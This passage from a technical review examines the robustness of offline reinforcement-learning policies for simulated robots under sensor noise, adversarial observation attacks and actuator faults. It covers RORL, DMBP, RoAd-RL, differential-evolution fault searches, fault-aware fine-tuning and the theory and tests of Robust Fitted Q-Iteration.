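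The strength of the attacker's search mattered more than the choice of method. On Walker2d, using gradients in the action-difference attack lowered RORL's score from 91.0 to 56.9, a 34-point drop that exceeds RORL's 20-point lead over EDAC in the harder test. A better search would probably lower the scores further, so they are not worst-case results. They agree with a later comparison by Chen and colleagues, who call RORL the strongest of the offline robust methods they compared.

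### What the pessimistic penalty contributes

Yang and colleagues removed RORL's terms one at a time on Walker2d and averaged the scores over the five versions of the attacks. The full method scored 71.2. It scored 68.7 without Q-smoothing and 65.3 without policy smoothing. Removing the penalty for disagreement lowered the score most, to 45.2. Applying that penalty only at recorded states gave 52.4.

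The most pessimistic term was thus the most important one, even though the paper starts from the claim that conservatism can impair robustness. This is partly because the penalty also improves performance without any attack. Random noise barely affects the full method on this task, but removing the penalty lowered the score under that noise from 94.1 to 68.4. The drop probably reflects a policy that is worse overall more than one that is more sensitive to noise.

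Dividing each version's score under attack by its score under random noise gives a rough measure of robustness alone. Under the minimum-Q attack with random search, the full method kept 75% of its random-noise score, and the version without the penalty kept 52%. Under the action-difference attack, also with random search, the full method kept 97%, the version without the penalty 91%, and the version without policy smoothing 85%. So the penalty made the policy more robust, mainly against attacks designed to find low-value actions, while policy smoothing mattered more against attacks designed only to change the action.

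The penalty isn't always necessary, but smoothing without it can make a policy less robust. On HalfCheetah, Yang and colleagues set the penalty's weight to zero because ten networks were already pessimistic enough. Adding smoothing to EDAC on Walker2d helped slightly under the largest attacks but made performance under attack significantly worse overall. Adding it to IQL helped slightly on Walker2d and Hopper and had little effect on HalfCheetah.

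The claim and the ablation are compatible if robustness depends on which states a method is pessimistic about. CQL's penalty applies only at recorded states, but an attacker shows the policy nearby states, which RORL's pessimism also covers. This fits Weltevrede and colleagues' arm experiment, where the pattern of the pessimism mattered more than its amount. The evidence doesn't support the broader idea that less pessimism would have made these policies more robust.

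### Repairing the observation instead of the policy

Yang and Xu leave the trained policy as it is and clean the observation before the policy receives it. Their method, DMBP, is a diffusion model, the kind of network best known for generating images. In training, the method adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to a recorded state,

$$\tilde s_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,s_t+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\varepsilon,$$

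where $\bar\alpha_i$ becomes smaller as the noise level $i$ rises. The network learns to predict the noise by minimizing

$$\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(\tilde s_t,\,a_{t-1},\,h_{t-1},\,i)-\varepsilon\big\|^2.$$

The network uses the previous action $a_{t-1}$ and the recent states $h_{t-1}$ to estimate roughly where the robot should be. If the robot was tilted 4 degrees a moment ago and drove slowly forward, a reading of 9 is implausible, so the network moves the estimate back toward 4. During deployment, DMBP removes the predicted noise in small steps, runs this process 50 times in parallel, and passes the average to the policy. The policy itself remains static, but the system as a whole uses recent history.

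The true earlier states are not available during deployment, so the network must rely on its own earlier estimates, and errors can build up. Yang and Xu therefore train it on short sequences in which the later steps use the network's own reconstructions as history. On Hopper's expert data, training on single steps led to severe errors. Six-step sequences largely solved the problem, and longer ones added almost nothing.

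DMBP was tested with five offline methods. Each table entry gives the normalized score with true observations, then with random Gaussian noise, then with the same noise and DMBP.

| Dataset | Noise | CQL | TD3+BC | RORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah expert | 0.05 | 93.0 → 18.1 → 60.9 | 95.8 → 7.3 → 77.1 | 108.5 → 15.4 → 55.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 0.10 | 47.0 → 35.6 → 45.8 | 45.2 → 28.5 → 44.3 | 66.7 → 43.5 → 61.9 |
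| Hopper medium-replay | 0.10 | 96.9 → 47.5 → 89.1 | 80.9 → 14.4 → 71.9 | 103.1 → 85.9 → 103.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 0.15 | 79.9 → 48.6 → 73.6 | 84.7 → 16.5 → 77.9 | 88.7 → 89.4 → 89.0 |

DMBP recovered most of the lost score on the medium-replay data and less of it on the expert data. The dataset also affected how fragile the policies were without DMBP. On HalfCheetah at a noise level of 0.10, CQL trained on expert data fell from 93.0 to 7.4, while CQL trained on the more varied medium-replay data scored 35.6. The pattern was the same on Hopper, but on Walker2d CQL kept about 90% of its score with either dataset.

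RORL's collapse on HalfCheetah's expert data may not contradict Yang and colleagues' results, because the tests differ. Yang and Xu did not rescale the readings, so noise of 0.05 can be very large for a reading that hardly varies. They also trained RORL themselves with its recommended settings. Yang and colleagues published settings with the larger training boxes only for the three medium datasets, so Yang and Xu probably used the less robust version meant for ordinary benchmarks.

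DMBP usually helped against deliberate attacks too, although the attacker only chose the worst of 20 random samples and did not use gradients. One exception was Hopper's expert data, where RORL scored 79.8 alone and 59.4 with DMBP under the minimum-Q attack. Yang and Xu also set between one and five sensor readings to zero after the start of the episode and used the diffusion model to fill them in. In this test, policies trained on medium-replay data lost little of their normal performance with DMBP.

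DMBP learns from the dataset how the machine normally moves, and Yang and Xu's tests keep the physics unchanged. If the robot skids on a wet ramp and its sensors report this correctly, DMBP could mistake the reading for noise and pull it back toward what would have happened on a dry ramp. DMBP also needs clean training data, according to *ADG* (2025). Real sensor errors may also last longer than noise that changes at every step. In *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025) criticize the reliance on synthetic perturbations and use a diffusion model as part of a method for handling offsets that appear suddenly and vary over time.

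### RoAd-RL and simpler defenses

DMBP is an inference-time defense, which means it works during deployment without retraining the policy. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, compare seven simpler defenses of this kind, such as averaging recent observations or replacing suspicious ones. They trained six policies online, using SAC, PPO and DQN (a form of Q-learning for discrete actions), on a simulated moon landing (LunarLander) and a highway driving task. The results therefore apply to offline policies only by analogy.

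The three attacks all use gradients. FGSM takes a single step, PGD takes ten smaller ones, and JSMA changes only the most influential readings. Including the cases of no attack and no defense, there are 192 combinations, each tested with values of $\epsilon$ up to 0.05. The score is the average return over these values divided by the return with no attack and no defense, so 1 means no loss.

Averaging observations over time gave mixed results in Mohan and colleagues' experiments, although they conclude that it consistently performs well. On LunarLander, averaging the last three observations raised SAC's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. On the highway task, the same attack had no effect on SAC, which scored 1.004 undefended, and averaging lowered this to 0.530. An average of past readings lags behind the true state, which could explain the drop.

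Other defenses lowered scores more than the attacks did. FGSM lowered DQN's score on LunarLander to 0.793, and a detector that replaces suspicious observations with the last one it accepted lowered it to −2.018. The PPO results provide little evidence about robustness. On LunarLander the policy was so weak that attacks raised its score, and on the highway its score was 1.000 under every reported attack and defense, as it would be if the policy ignored its observations.

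A defense can lower a policy's score more than the attack it guards against, so it also needs to be tested with accurate sensors. Yang and Xu's main comparison doesn't include a score for DMBP under that condition.

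## Actuator faults in simulated legged robots

A policy can receive accurate observations and still fail because the motors don't carry out its commands. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, tested this on three simulated robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, which have three, six and eight motors. A fault multiplies the torque that the policy commands at each joint $i$ by a constant factor:

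$$\tilde a_{t,i}=(1+\delta_i)\,a_{t,i},\qquad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon.$$

For Hopper and HalfCheetah, $\epsilon$ is 0.3, so each motor delivers between 70% and 130% of the commanded torque. For Ant, $\epsilon$ is 0.5. The factors stay the same throughout an episode, whereas the attacks on RORL could change the false observation at every step.

Ayabe and colleagues tested each policy for 1,000 episodes under each of three conditions: a healthy robot, random factors drawn anew for each episode, and an adversarial fault, which was the most damaging set of factors a search found for that policy.

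### How differential evolution finds a damaging fault

The search method comes from *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto, 2022). It needs only the returns from simulated walks, so it works the same way on any policy and, unlike the minimum-Q attack on observations, doesn't depend on an accurate Q-function.

Differential evolution starts with a population of random faults: 45 for Hopper, 90 for HalfCheetah and 120 for Ant. In each of 30 generations, it tries to replace every fault $\delta$ in the population with a more damaging one. It takes the most damaging fault so far and adds a scaled difference between two others chosen at random:

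$$v=\delta_{\text{best}}+F\,\big(\delta^{(r_1)}-\delta^{(r_2)}\big),\qquad 0.5<F\le 1.$$

Suppose the best fault for Hopper is (0.20, −0.30, 0.10), the other two are (0.10, 0, −0.20) and (−0.10, 0.10, 0.10), and $F$ is 0.8. Then $v$ is (0.36, −0.38, −0.14). The new candidate takes each joint's value from $v$ with a probability of 70% and otherwise keeps the value from $\delta$, with at least one value coming from $v$. The search clips any value outside the limits to ±0.3. It then runs the policy with the new fault and keeps either that fault or $\delta$, whichever gives the lower average return. The steps are long early in the search, when the faults differ widely, and shrink as the faults become more alike.

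Otomo and colleagues averaged results over 100 walks for each candidate fault, so a search on Ant takes 360,000 walks, which is feasible only in simulation. Given the same computing time, differential evolution found a more damaging fault for Ant than random search or numerical gradients did, but a worse one may exist.

In one study, the most damaging fault for an Ant policy trained with PPO strengthened the motors in three legs by 33% to 49% and left the fourth leg almost unchanged, which resembles bad calibration more than wear. The extra upward force tended to make the robot fall.

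### Offline and online policies under the same faults

Ayabe and colleagues trained the offline methods TD3+BC, IQL and BCQ on D4RL's expert data. BCQ trains a generative network to propose actions like the recorded ones, adjusts each proposal slightly and picks the one with the highest Q-value. For comparison, they trained PPO, SAC and TD3 online on the healthy robots. The table gives the average return on the healthy robot, then under random faults, then under the adversarial fault.

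| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ (offline) | 2,371 / 1,556 / 282 | 11,414 / 8,036 / 244 | 4,511 / 3,102 / −1,129 |
| TD3+BC (offline) | 3,597 / 2,027 / 424 | 11,713 / 9,034 / 1,227 | 4,715 / 3,317 / −1,209 |
| IQL (offline) | 1,631 / 1,290 / 421 | 9,316 / 6,198 / 313 | 4,175 / 2,851 / −1,503 |
| PPO (online) | 2,529 / 1,456 / 346 | 6,822 / 6,579 / 5,985 | 5,698 / 4,975 / 2,654 |
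| SAC (online) | 3,148 / 1,945 / 445 | 7,664 / 5,610 / 2,841 | 6,070 / 4,226 / 942 |
| TD3 (online) | 3,439 / 2,706 / 487 | 7,076 / 5,801 / 3,713 | 5,154 / 3,349 / 685 |

Under the adversarial fault, the offline methods scored an average of 595 on HalfCheetah and −1,280 on Ant, while the online methods averaged 4,180 and 1,427. On both robots, even the best offline method scored lower than the worst online one. Ant's reward penalizes torque and contact forces, so a robot that exerts force without moving forward can score below zero. On Hopper, almost every policy failed, and the averages of 376 offline and 426 online are too close to show which group is better.

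The paper also concludes that offline methods are significantly more vulnerable to random faults, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for adversarial faults. On HalfCheetah, the offline methods had the higher average return under random faults (7,756 against 5,997), though they lost a larger share of their return with healthy motors (28% against 17%). On Ant and Hopper, the offline methods were behind with healthy motors, but the gap shrank under random faults, from 1,174 points to 1,093 on Ant and from 506 to 412 on Hopper. Ordinary faults are probably more like random faults than like those found by a long search, so the large gap in the adversarial test may overstate the difference in practice.

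The paper's standard deviations describe variation between episodes, so they don't show how much results might vary between training runs. On Hopper, that variation could be large. The paper's IQL policy has a normalized score of about 51 with working motors, while an IQL policy that the same group later trained on the same kind of data scored 107.6. The later policy still fell to 15.8 under an adversarial fault.

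### More varied data, more robust policies

Ayabe and colleagues then trained the same three methods on D4RL's medium and medium-expert data. The next table gives the offline averages with healthy motors and with the adversarial fault.

| Training data | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,533 / 376 | 10,814 / 595 | 4,467 / −1,280 |
| Medium-expert | 2,289 / 462 | 9,756 / 1,817 | 4,323 / 1,459 |
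| Medium | 1,733 / 649 | 5,536 / 3,281 | 3,980 / 1,711 |
| None (online methods) | 3,039 / 426 | 7,187 / 4,180 | 5,641 / 1,427 |

The paper prints 700 for Hopper under the adversarial fault with medium-expert data, but the results for the three methods average 462.

When trained on medium data, the offline methods did better than the online ones on Hopper and Ant under the adversarial fault. On HalfCheetah they still had a lower return, but they kept 59% of their fault-free return, about the same as the online methods (58%). The broad claim that offline learning makes policies more fragile therefore holds in this study mainly for policies trained on expert data.

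Ayabe and colleagues attribute the improvement to broader coverage of states and actions. To measure coverage, they pooled the expert and medium data for each robot, divided the state-action pairs into 100 clusters, and compared how evenly each dataset was spread over them. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the medium data was spread more evenly. On Hopper, the two datasets were spread almost identically, and the gain in return was smallest.

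Medium data also comes from a weaker policy, though. HalfCheetah's reward mostly reflects speed, so a policy trained on medium data runs more slowly, and a slower gait may leave more room for error. The medium-expert results for TD3+BC help to separate these explanations. On HalfCheetah, adding medium data to expert data barely changed the healthy return, from 11,713 to 11,729, but raised the return under the adversarial fault from 1,227 to 2,273. On Ant, the healthy return fell by only 3%, while the return under the fault rose from −1,209 to 1,837. So the policies became more robust without slowing down much. The combined dataset is also twice as large, which could explain some of the gain, but variety helped more than size in the Procgen experiments, and the same may be true here.

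### Why changing the recorded actions failed

Online methods often gain robustness by training with perturbed actions. Ayabe and colleagues tried this offline by multiplying every action in the expert data by the factors of a random or adversarial fault, leaving the recorded states and rewards unchanged, and training on the result. For this experiment they reduced $\epsilon$ to 0.3 on Ant, where the expert-trained policies averaged 1,689 under the adversarial fault.

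The random version made little consistent difference. Under the adversarial fault, the average rose from 376 to 444 on Hopper and from 1,689 to 2,036 on Ant, but fell from 595 to 437 on HalfCheetah. Random factors average 1, so the policies probably learned something close to the original commands.

Policies trained with the adversarial version performed very poorly even on robots without faults, with average returns of 454 on Hopper, 857 on HalfCheetah and 1,069 on Ant. Ayabe and colleagues explain that the altered data contains the perturbed actions but not their outcomes, so a policy cannot learn from it which actions would correct for a fault.

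Suppose the log shows that the delivery robot commanded a speed of 2 and reached the top of the ramp. If the fault multiplies commands by 1.3, the altered record shows a command of 2.6 with the same outcome, a combination that never occurred. A policy that learns from this record commands 2.6. A healthy motor then delivers 2.6, and a faulty one delivers 3.38, which tips the robot over. The faulty motor would deliver 2 if the policy commanded about 1.54. The altered data therefore trains the policy to apply the fault to its own commands instead of canceling it.

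If this account is right, a policy trained on adversarially altered data should do about as badly on a healthy robot as an expert-trained policy does under the fault, and it mostly does. On HalfCheetah, the returns for BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL were 427, 1,737 and 407 for policies trained on altered data and run on a healthy robot, and 244, 1,227 and 313 for expert-trained policies under the fault. The main exception is TD3+BC on Ant, where the corresponding returns were −159 and 1,432. Random faults raised the average HalfCheetah return of the policies trained on altered data from 857 to 1,805, probably because some of the faults partly canceled the distortion that the policies had learned.

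When a fault multiplies each motor's command by a factor $1+\delta$, dividing the recorded actions by these factors would give the correct transitions, because a faulty motor that receives $a/(1+\delta)$ does exactly what a healthy one does with $a$. The reward would need a correction wherever it depends on the command, and some of the new commands might exceed the motor's limits. The method also requires knowing the factors in advance. Weak motors need larger commands and strong motors need smaller ones, so a static policy that isn't given the factor can only output a compromise between the two.

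### Whether conservatism is to blame

Ayabe and colleagues began with the hypothesis that staying close to the recorded actions makes a policy vulnerable to faults that the data doesn't contain. In October 2025, three of the four researchers, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, made the stronger claim that conservative offline learning and robustness to action perturbations are incompatible (*Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*).

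They support this with a lemma. If coping with a fault requires, in some states, commands further from the behavior policy than a method's constraint allows, the method can't generally be expected to learn those commands from fault-free data. The lemma follows almost directly from its premise, and none of the experiments tests whether that premise holds for these robots. They also accept that robustness may be possible offline if the dataset already covers the necessary commands.

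Without the conservatism constraint, the policy would still not learn to handle a motor that delivers 130% of the commanded torque, because data from a healthy robot contain no examples of that fault.

The 2024 comparison cannot show whether conservatism made the offline policies less robust, because the offline and online groups also differ in other ways. It includes no offline method without conservatism, and it doesn't vary the strength of the constraint in the methods it does include. The closest pair is TD3+BC and TD3, which differ in the cloning term. But TD3 also collected its own data, including noisy actions and their real outcomes, so its training covered some small action perturbations. On HalfCheetah with healthy motors, the expert-trained offline policies earned about 50% more return than the online ones, so they had more return to lose and may have been running closer to the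 robot's limits. This doesn't explain the result on Ant, where the online policies had the higher healthy return and still did better under the fault.

The results within each group also suggest that conservatism alone does not explain the differences in robustness. The offline methods have the same constraints whether they train on expert or medium data, yet their robustness changed greatly with the data. Among the online methods, which have no such constraints, PPO kept 88% of its HalfCheetah return under the adversarial fault and SAC only 37%. Conservatism may still contribute, since it ties a policy more closely to its training data even when that data is narrow, but the evidence that the data affects robustness is much stronger.

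### Fine-tuning with faults

In the 2025 paper, Ayabe and colleagues also propose a remedy that provides the missing outcomes. They first trained TD3+BC policies on expert data, then ran differential evolution against these policies and stored the faults it found. Next, they trained the policies online for another million steps with ordinary TD3, without the cloning term. They applied a stored fault in each episode with probability $q$, which was 0.5 for Hopper and 0.1 for the other two robots. For comparison, they fine-tuned other policies with random faults or none, and trained policies from scratch with adversarial faults. The table gives normalized scores averaged over five runs, first with healthy motors and then under the adversarial fault.

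| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 111.1 / 13.7 | 96.6 / 12.1 | 119.9 / −21.0 |
| Fine-tuned, no faults | 88.5 / 16.7 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 |
| Fine-tuned, random faults | 102.5 / 57.4 | 93.7 / 51.7 | 134.2 / 56.2 |
| Fine-tuned, adversarial faults | 84.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 91.6 |
| From scratch, adversarial faults | 80.9 / 57.0 | 34.2 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 24.0 |

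Fine-tuning with adversarial faults gave the best scores under those faults on all three robots. On HalfCheetah and Ant, it reduced scores with healthy motors only slightly or not at all, so a fast gait can also be fairly robust. Fine-tuning without faults also helped on these two robots, which suggests that some of the weakness came from limited experience in general.

However, the adversarial test uses faults that the search found for the original offline policy. The fine-tuned policies may have other weaknesses that this test misses, and they might score better simply because they walk differently. Under random faults, which are not tailored to any policy, fine-tuning without faults did not improve HalfCheetah's score, which went from 75.0 to 73.4, but it raised Ant's from 86.6 to 103.4 and Hopper's from 62.9 to 78.5.

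Ayabe and colleagues varied conservatism more directly by keeping the cloning term while fine-tuning with adversarial faults. These policies improved more slowly and ended slightly worse than those fine-tuned without the term, so it hinders adaptation, but only modestly once the policy can experience faults. This may understate the effect of conservatism in purely offline training, because most or all of the stored data during fine-tuning comes from the robot's new trials. The cloning term therefore probably pulls the policy toward its own recent actions more than toward the expert's.

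The result also holds for IQL policies fine-tuned with SAC. Under the adversarial fault, their scores rose from 4.9 to 65.9 on HalfCheetah, from −24.0 to 113.9 on Ant, and from 15.8 to 66.9 on Hopper. However, the Hopper score with healthy motors fell from 107.6 to 73.6.

### How often to apply the faults

Too many faulty episodes can make a policy worse on a healthy robot. Ayabe and colleagues therefore compared a steady increase in $q$ with an adaptive schedule that depends on recent results:

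$$q_{n+1}=q_n+\eta\,(\bar R_n-\bar R_{n-1}),\qquad \bar R_n=0.9\,R_n+0.1\,\bar R_{n-1}.$$

Here $R_n$ is the policy's score in the latest evaluation, which includes faults at the current rate. If the smoothed score $\bar R$ rises by 0.05, $q$ rises by 0.05 on Hopper, where $\eta$ is 1, and by 0.015 on Ant, where $\eta$ is 0.3. If $\bar R$ falls, faults become less frequent. The paper proves that a change in $q$ is safe on average if it lowers the score by no more than the latest round of training raised it. The schedule follows this idea but can't guarantee that the condition holds, because it doesn't measure how sensitive the policy is to $q$.

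After three million steps, the two schedules gave similar scores under the adversarial fault. On Hopper, the adaptive schedule scored 81.5 and the steady one 79.1; the scores were 75.1 and 76.4 on HalfCheetah, and 118.5 and 117.7 on Ant. With healthy motors, the adaptive schedule did better by 21.0 points on Hopper, 4.3 on HalfCheetah and 7.1 on Ant. The Hopper difference is hard to trust, because the adaptive policy's score fell from 100.2 to 75.0 and then rose to 97.5 over the three million steps.

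Both schedules move from few faults to many. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control* (Okamoto, Kera and Kawamoto, 2021), found that going from hard conditions to easy ones worked better when training a four-legged robot online. The fine-tuning study doesn't test that order.

### Faults that change and faults that the policy can estimate

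The robustness gained in fine-tuning is partly specific to the type of fault. Ayabe and colleagues also tested a fault that changes at every step, with factors chosen to lower the Q-value of the executed action. On Ant, the offline policy scored 72.1 under this changing fault and −21.0 under constant faults. Fine-tuning with constant faults on the adaptive schedule lowered the first score to 49.6 and raised the second to 118.5. Fine-tuning with the changing fault raised them to 97.1 and 103.1, respectively. But on HalfCheetah, fine-tuning with the changing fault reduced the score with healthy motors to 70.1, compared with 93.0 after fine-tuning with constant faults.

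A policy can identify a constant fault from the robot's recent movements. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) train policies online in simulation with faults that only weaken the joints, to between 70% and 0% of their normal strength. A second network estimates each joint's remaining strength from the last ten observations and actions, and the policy receives these estimates as an input. The simulator provides the true values for training this network, but they are not needed during deployment.

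On flat ground, a simulated four-legged Go2 robot had an average return of 12.4 when trained without faults, 18.2 when trained with them, and 36.1 when it could also estimate them. For the two-legged Cassie, the returns were 14.9, 16.9 and 52.1. Training with faults but without estimating them helped much less here than in Ayabe and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. This may be because Ayabe and colleagues used the same stored faults in training and testing, while Zhang and colleagues tested each of these robots on 1,840 combinations of weakened joints, too many for one fixed way of walking to suit them all.

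## Robust Fitted Q-Iteration and worst-case physics

Ayabe and colleagues' altered datasets failed because they contained faulty commands without the outcomes of those commands. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022) designed Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI) to work without such outcomes. It uses only data from the nominal environment to prepare a policy for the worst physics in a set of possibilities. They prove that RFQI comes close to the best possible worst-case return, and in their experiments it often beats its non-robust counterpart. However, most of the physical changes in the experiments fall outside the set that the proof covers.

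### The uncertainty set

In a robust Markov decision process with uncertainty set $\mathcal P$, the best robust policy is the one with the highest worst-case return, $\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J(\pi;P)$. Panaganti and colleagues define the set separately for each state and action:

$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\big\{P:\ D_{TV}(P,P_0(\cdot|s,a))\le\rho\big\},\qquad D_{TV}(P,P_0)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|P(s')-P_0(s'|s,a)\big|.$$

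The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Changing the probabilities of two outcomes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3 moves 0.2 of the probability, so the distance is 0.2. The radius $\rho$ is the largest distance allowed.

A set built this way is state-action-rectangular, which means that the worst case for one state and action places no limit on the worst case for another. The worst model could make the delivery robot's ramp slippery at speed 2 and dry at speed 1, although real rain would affect both. The set therefore contains some implausible physics, but in return the worst case can be computed one step at a time. With $V(s')=\max_b Q(s',b)$, the robust Bellman operator is

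$$(TQ)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}[V(s')].$$

Applying $T$ repeatedly brings any starting Q-function closer to a single fixed point, the Q-function of the best robust policy.

For example, suppose the delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for a step up the ramp. It reaches a state worth 10 with probability 0.9, and otherwise tips over into a state worth 0. With a discount of 0.9, the ordinary target is $1+0.9\times9=9.1$. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the worst model moves 0.2 of the probability from the good state to the bad one. The expected next value falls from 9 to 7, and the target falls to 7.3.

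### Computing the worst case from nominal data

The dataset contains no transitions from the worst model, so an offline learner needs a formula for this minimum that uses only $P_0$. One can derive it by capping the values at some threshold $\eta$. Capping cannot raise an average, so for every model $P$

$$\mathbb E_P[V]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_P[\min(V,\eta)]\ =\ \eta-\mathbb E_P[(\eta-V)_+],$$

where $(x)_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The shortfall $(\eta-V)_+$ lies between 0 and $\eta-V_{\min}$, where $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state and $\eta$ is at least $V_{\min}$. Moving at most $\rho$ of the probability can therefore raise the average shortfall by at most $\rho(\eta-V_{\min})$, and

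$$\mathbb E_P[V]\ \ge\ \eta-\mathbb E_{P_0}[(\eta-V)_+]-\rho(\eta-V_{\min}).$$

The right-hand side depends only on nominal transitions. It equals the true worst case when $\eta$ is the highest value left after removing the top $\rho$ of the probability. Maximizing over $\eta$ thus gives the exact minimum over models. If $V_{\min}$ is 0, the operator becomes

$$(TQ)(s,a)=r(s,a)-\gamma\min_{\eta\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_0}\big[(\eta-V(s'))_+\big]-(1-\rho)\,\eta\Big\}.$$

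This is the dual form. On the ramp with $\eta=10$, the average shortfall is $0.1\times10=1$ and $(1-\rho)\eta$ is 8, so the expression in braces is −7 and the target is again 7.3. The minimum is at $\eta=10$; thresholds of 8 and 12 give larger values, −5.6 and −6.6.

Nobody can search all the states of a robot for the lowest value, so Panaganti and colleagues assume that there is a fail state, which gives no reward and which the system never leaves under any model in the set. This state has a value of 0, which is the lowest possible because rewards in their theory are never negative. $V_{\min}$ can therefore be set to 0. They consider the assumption natural for robots and give the example of one that collapses and cannot get up.

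### The two steps of RFQI

The best threshold differs between states and actions, and solving for each one separately would take far too long. RFQI therefore trains a second network, $g(s,a)$, to output it. Each round of training has two steps. With the current Q-function fixed, RFQI chooses $g$ to minimize

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\big(g(s_i,a_i)-V(s_i')\big)_+-(1-\rho)\,g(s_i,a_i)\Big].$$

This is quantile regression. With $\rho=0.2$, $g$ learns the 80th percentile of the next state's value, which is 10 on the ramp. RFQI then fits the new Q-function to the targets

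$$y_i=r_i-\gamma\big(g(s_i,a_i)-V(s_i')\big)_++\gamma(1-\rho)\,g(s_i,a_i).$$

On the ramp, a record of a successful step has a target of 8.2 and a record of tipping over has a target of −0.8. The weighted average of the two targets is 7.3.

The main theorem limits how far the policy $\pi_K$ after $K$ rounds can fall short of the best robust policy $\pi^*$. If $J$ is the worst-case return, then with a probability of at least $1-2\delta$

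$$J^{\pi^*}-J^{\pi_K}\ \le\ H^2\gamma^K+H^2\sqrt C\,\big(\gamma\,\varepsilon_g+\sqrt{6\,\varepsilon_Q}\big)+\frac{16H^3}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{18\,C\,L}{N}},$$

where $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ and $L=\log(2|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)$.

The leading term shrinks with more rounds. The errors $\varepsilon_Q$ and $\varepsilon_g$ in the middle term depend on how well the chosen function families, $\mathcal F$ for $Q$ and $\mathcal G$ for $g$, can represent the functions they need to. The last term shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of transitions. The constant $C$ measures coverage. Under $P_0$, no policy may visit a state-action pair more than $\sqrt C$ times as frequently as the pair appears in the data.

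The theorem shows that the error vanishes with enough data, but its bound is too loose to be useful for the experiments. With a discount of 0.99, a radius of 0.5 and a million transitions, the last term of the bound is about 136,000 even if $C$ and $L$ are both 1, while the highest possible return with rewards of at most 1 is 100.

The theorem also includes no pessimism about the data, because it assumes that the dataset covers every policy's actions well. Real datasets rarely do, so Panaganti and colleagues built their program on BCQ, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The tested method is therefore pessimistic about both unrecorded actions and the physics.

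### Tests on CartPole, Hopper and HalfCheetah

The main comparison is with Fitted Q-Iteration (FQI), which is the same program without $g$ and with ordinary targets. Both methods used the same data, so the comparison isolates the effect of the robust target well.

In CartPole, a cart must keep a pole upright. The dataset came from a trained policy that took random actions 30% of the time. Panaganti and colleagues changed the force on the cart and the length of the pole, and disturbed the actions to imitate actuator noise. RFQI did better than FQI and than DQN trained online. When 40% of the actions were disturbed, its return was 75% higher than FQI's. RFQI performed about as well as an online method trained on several versions of the physics.

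For Hopper, they used a dataset with many random actions and also D4RL's medium data, which they used for HalfCheetah too. These are the returns they report for some of the larger changes:

| Robot and data | Change | FQI | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed data | foot joint stiffness from 0 to 15 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, D4RL medium | joint damping changed by 30% | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| HalfCheetah, D4RL medium | joint stiffness changed by over 50% | 4,300 | 5,500 |

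With D4RL data, RFQI only matched FQI when the range of Hopper's motors or the stiffness of its thigh joint changed, and when HalfCheetah's joint damping or friction changed. Panaganti and colleagues suggest that the data was not representative enough for these parameters. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

The spread of the results is also hard to judge. Each average covers 20 seeded runs according to the main text, but 20 episodes according to the appendix. If these are episodes of a single trained policy, they don't measure variation between training runs. The shaded bands in the plots cover only half a standard deviation on each side.

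Panaganti and colleagues chose RFQI's radius by trying five values from 0.2 to 0.6. The best was 0.5 for CartPole and Hopper and 0.3 for HalfCheetah. If they compared these values in the changed simulators, as seems likely, RFQI was tuned on the test conditions, an advantage FQI did not have.

### Why a stiffer joint falls outside the set

The physics of these simulators is deterministic, so a given state and action always lead to the same next state. If Hopper's joint becomes stiffer, the same action leads to a slightly different state, perhaps with the foot a millimeter lower. The original model gives that state a probability of 0, while the new model gives it a probability of 1. The total variation distance between the models is therefore 1, the largest possible, however small the difference in position. A set needs a radius of 1 to contain the new model, and a set that large contains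 every possible model.

The proof therefore doesn't apply to the tests with changed stiffness, damping, gravity, force or pole length, but it can apply to the actuator noise in CartPole. If a disturbance replaces the command 40% of the time, the next state is the usual one at least 60% of the time, so the distance is at most 0.4, within the radius of 0.5.

A result by Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, helps to show what RFQI computes instead. They prove that, when the lowest value is 0, the worst case over a total variation set equals $1-\rho$ times the worst case over another set. That other set contains only models whose next states are also possible under $P_0$. In a deterministic simulator there is just one such state, so the exact RFQI target is

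$$y=r+\gamma(1-\rho)\,V(s').$$

This is ordinary FQI with a smaller discount. The corresponding worst-case model leaves the joints and motors unchanged but gives the robot a probability $\rho$ of collapsing permanently at each step. With the Hopper settings, the discount falls from 0.99 to 0.495, so a reward ten steps ahead has a weight of 0.0009 instead of 0.90. The resulting policy plans only a step or two ahead, and its training does not account for stiff joints.

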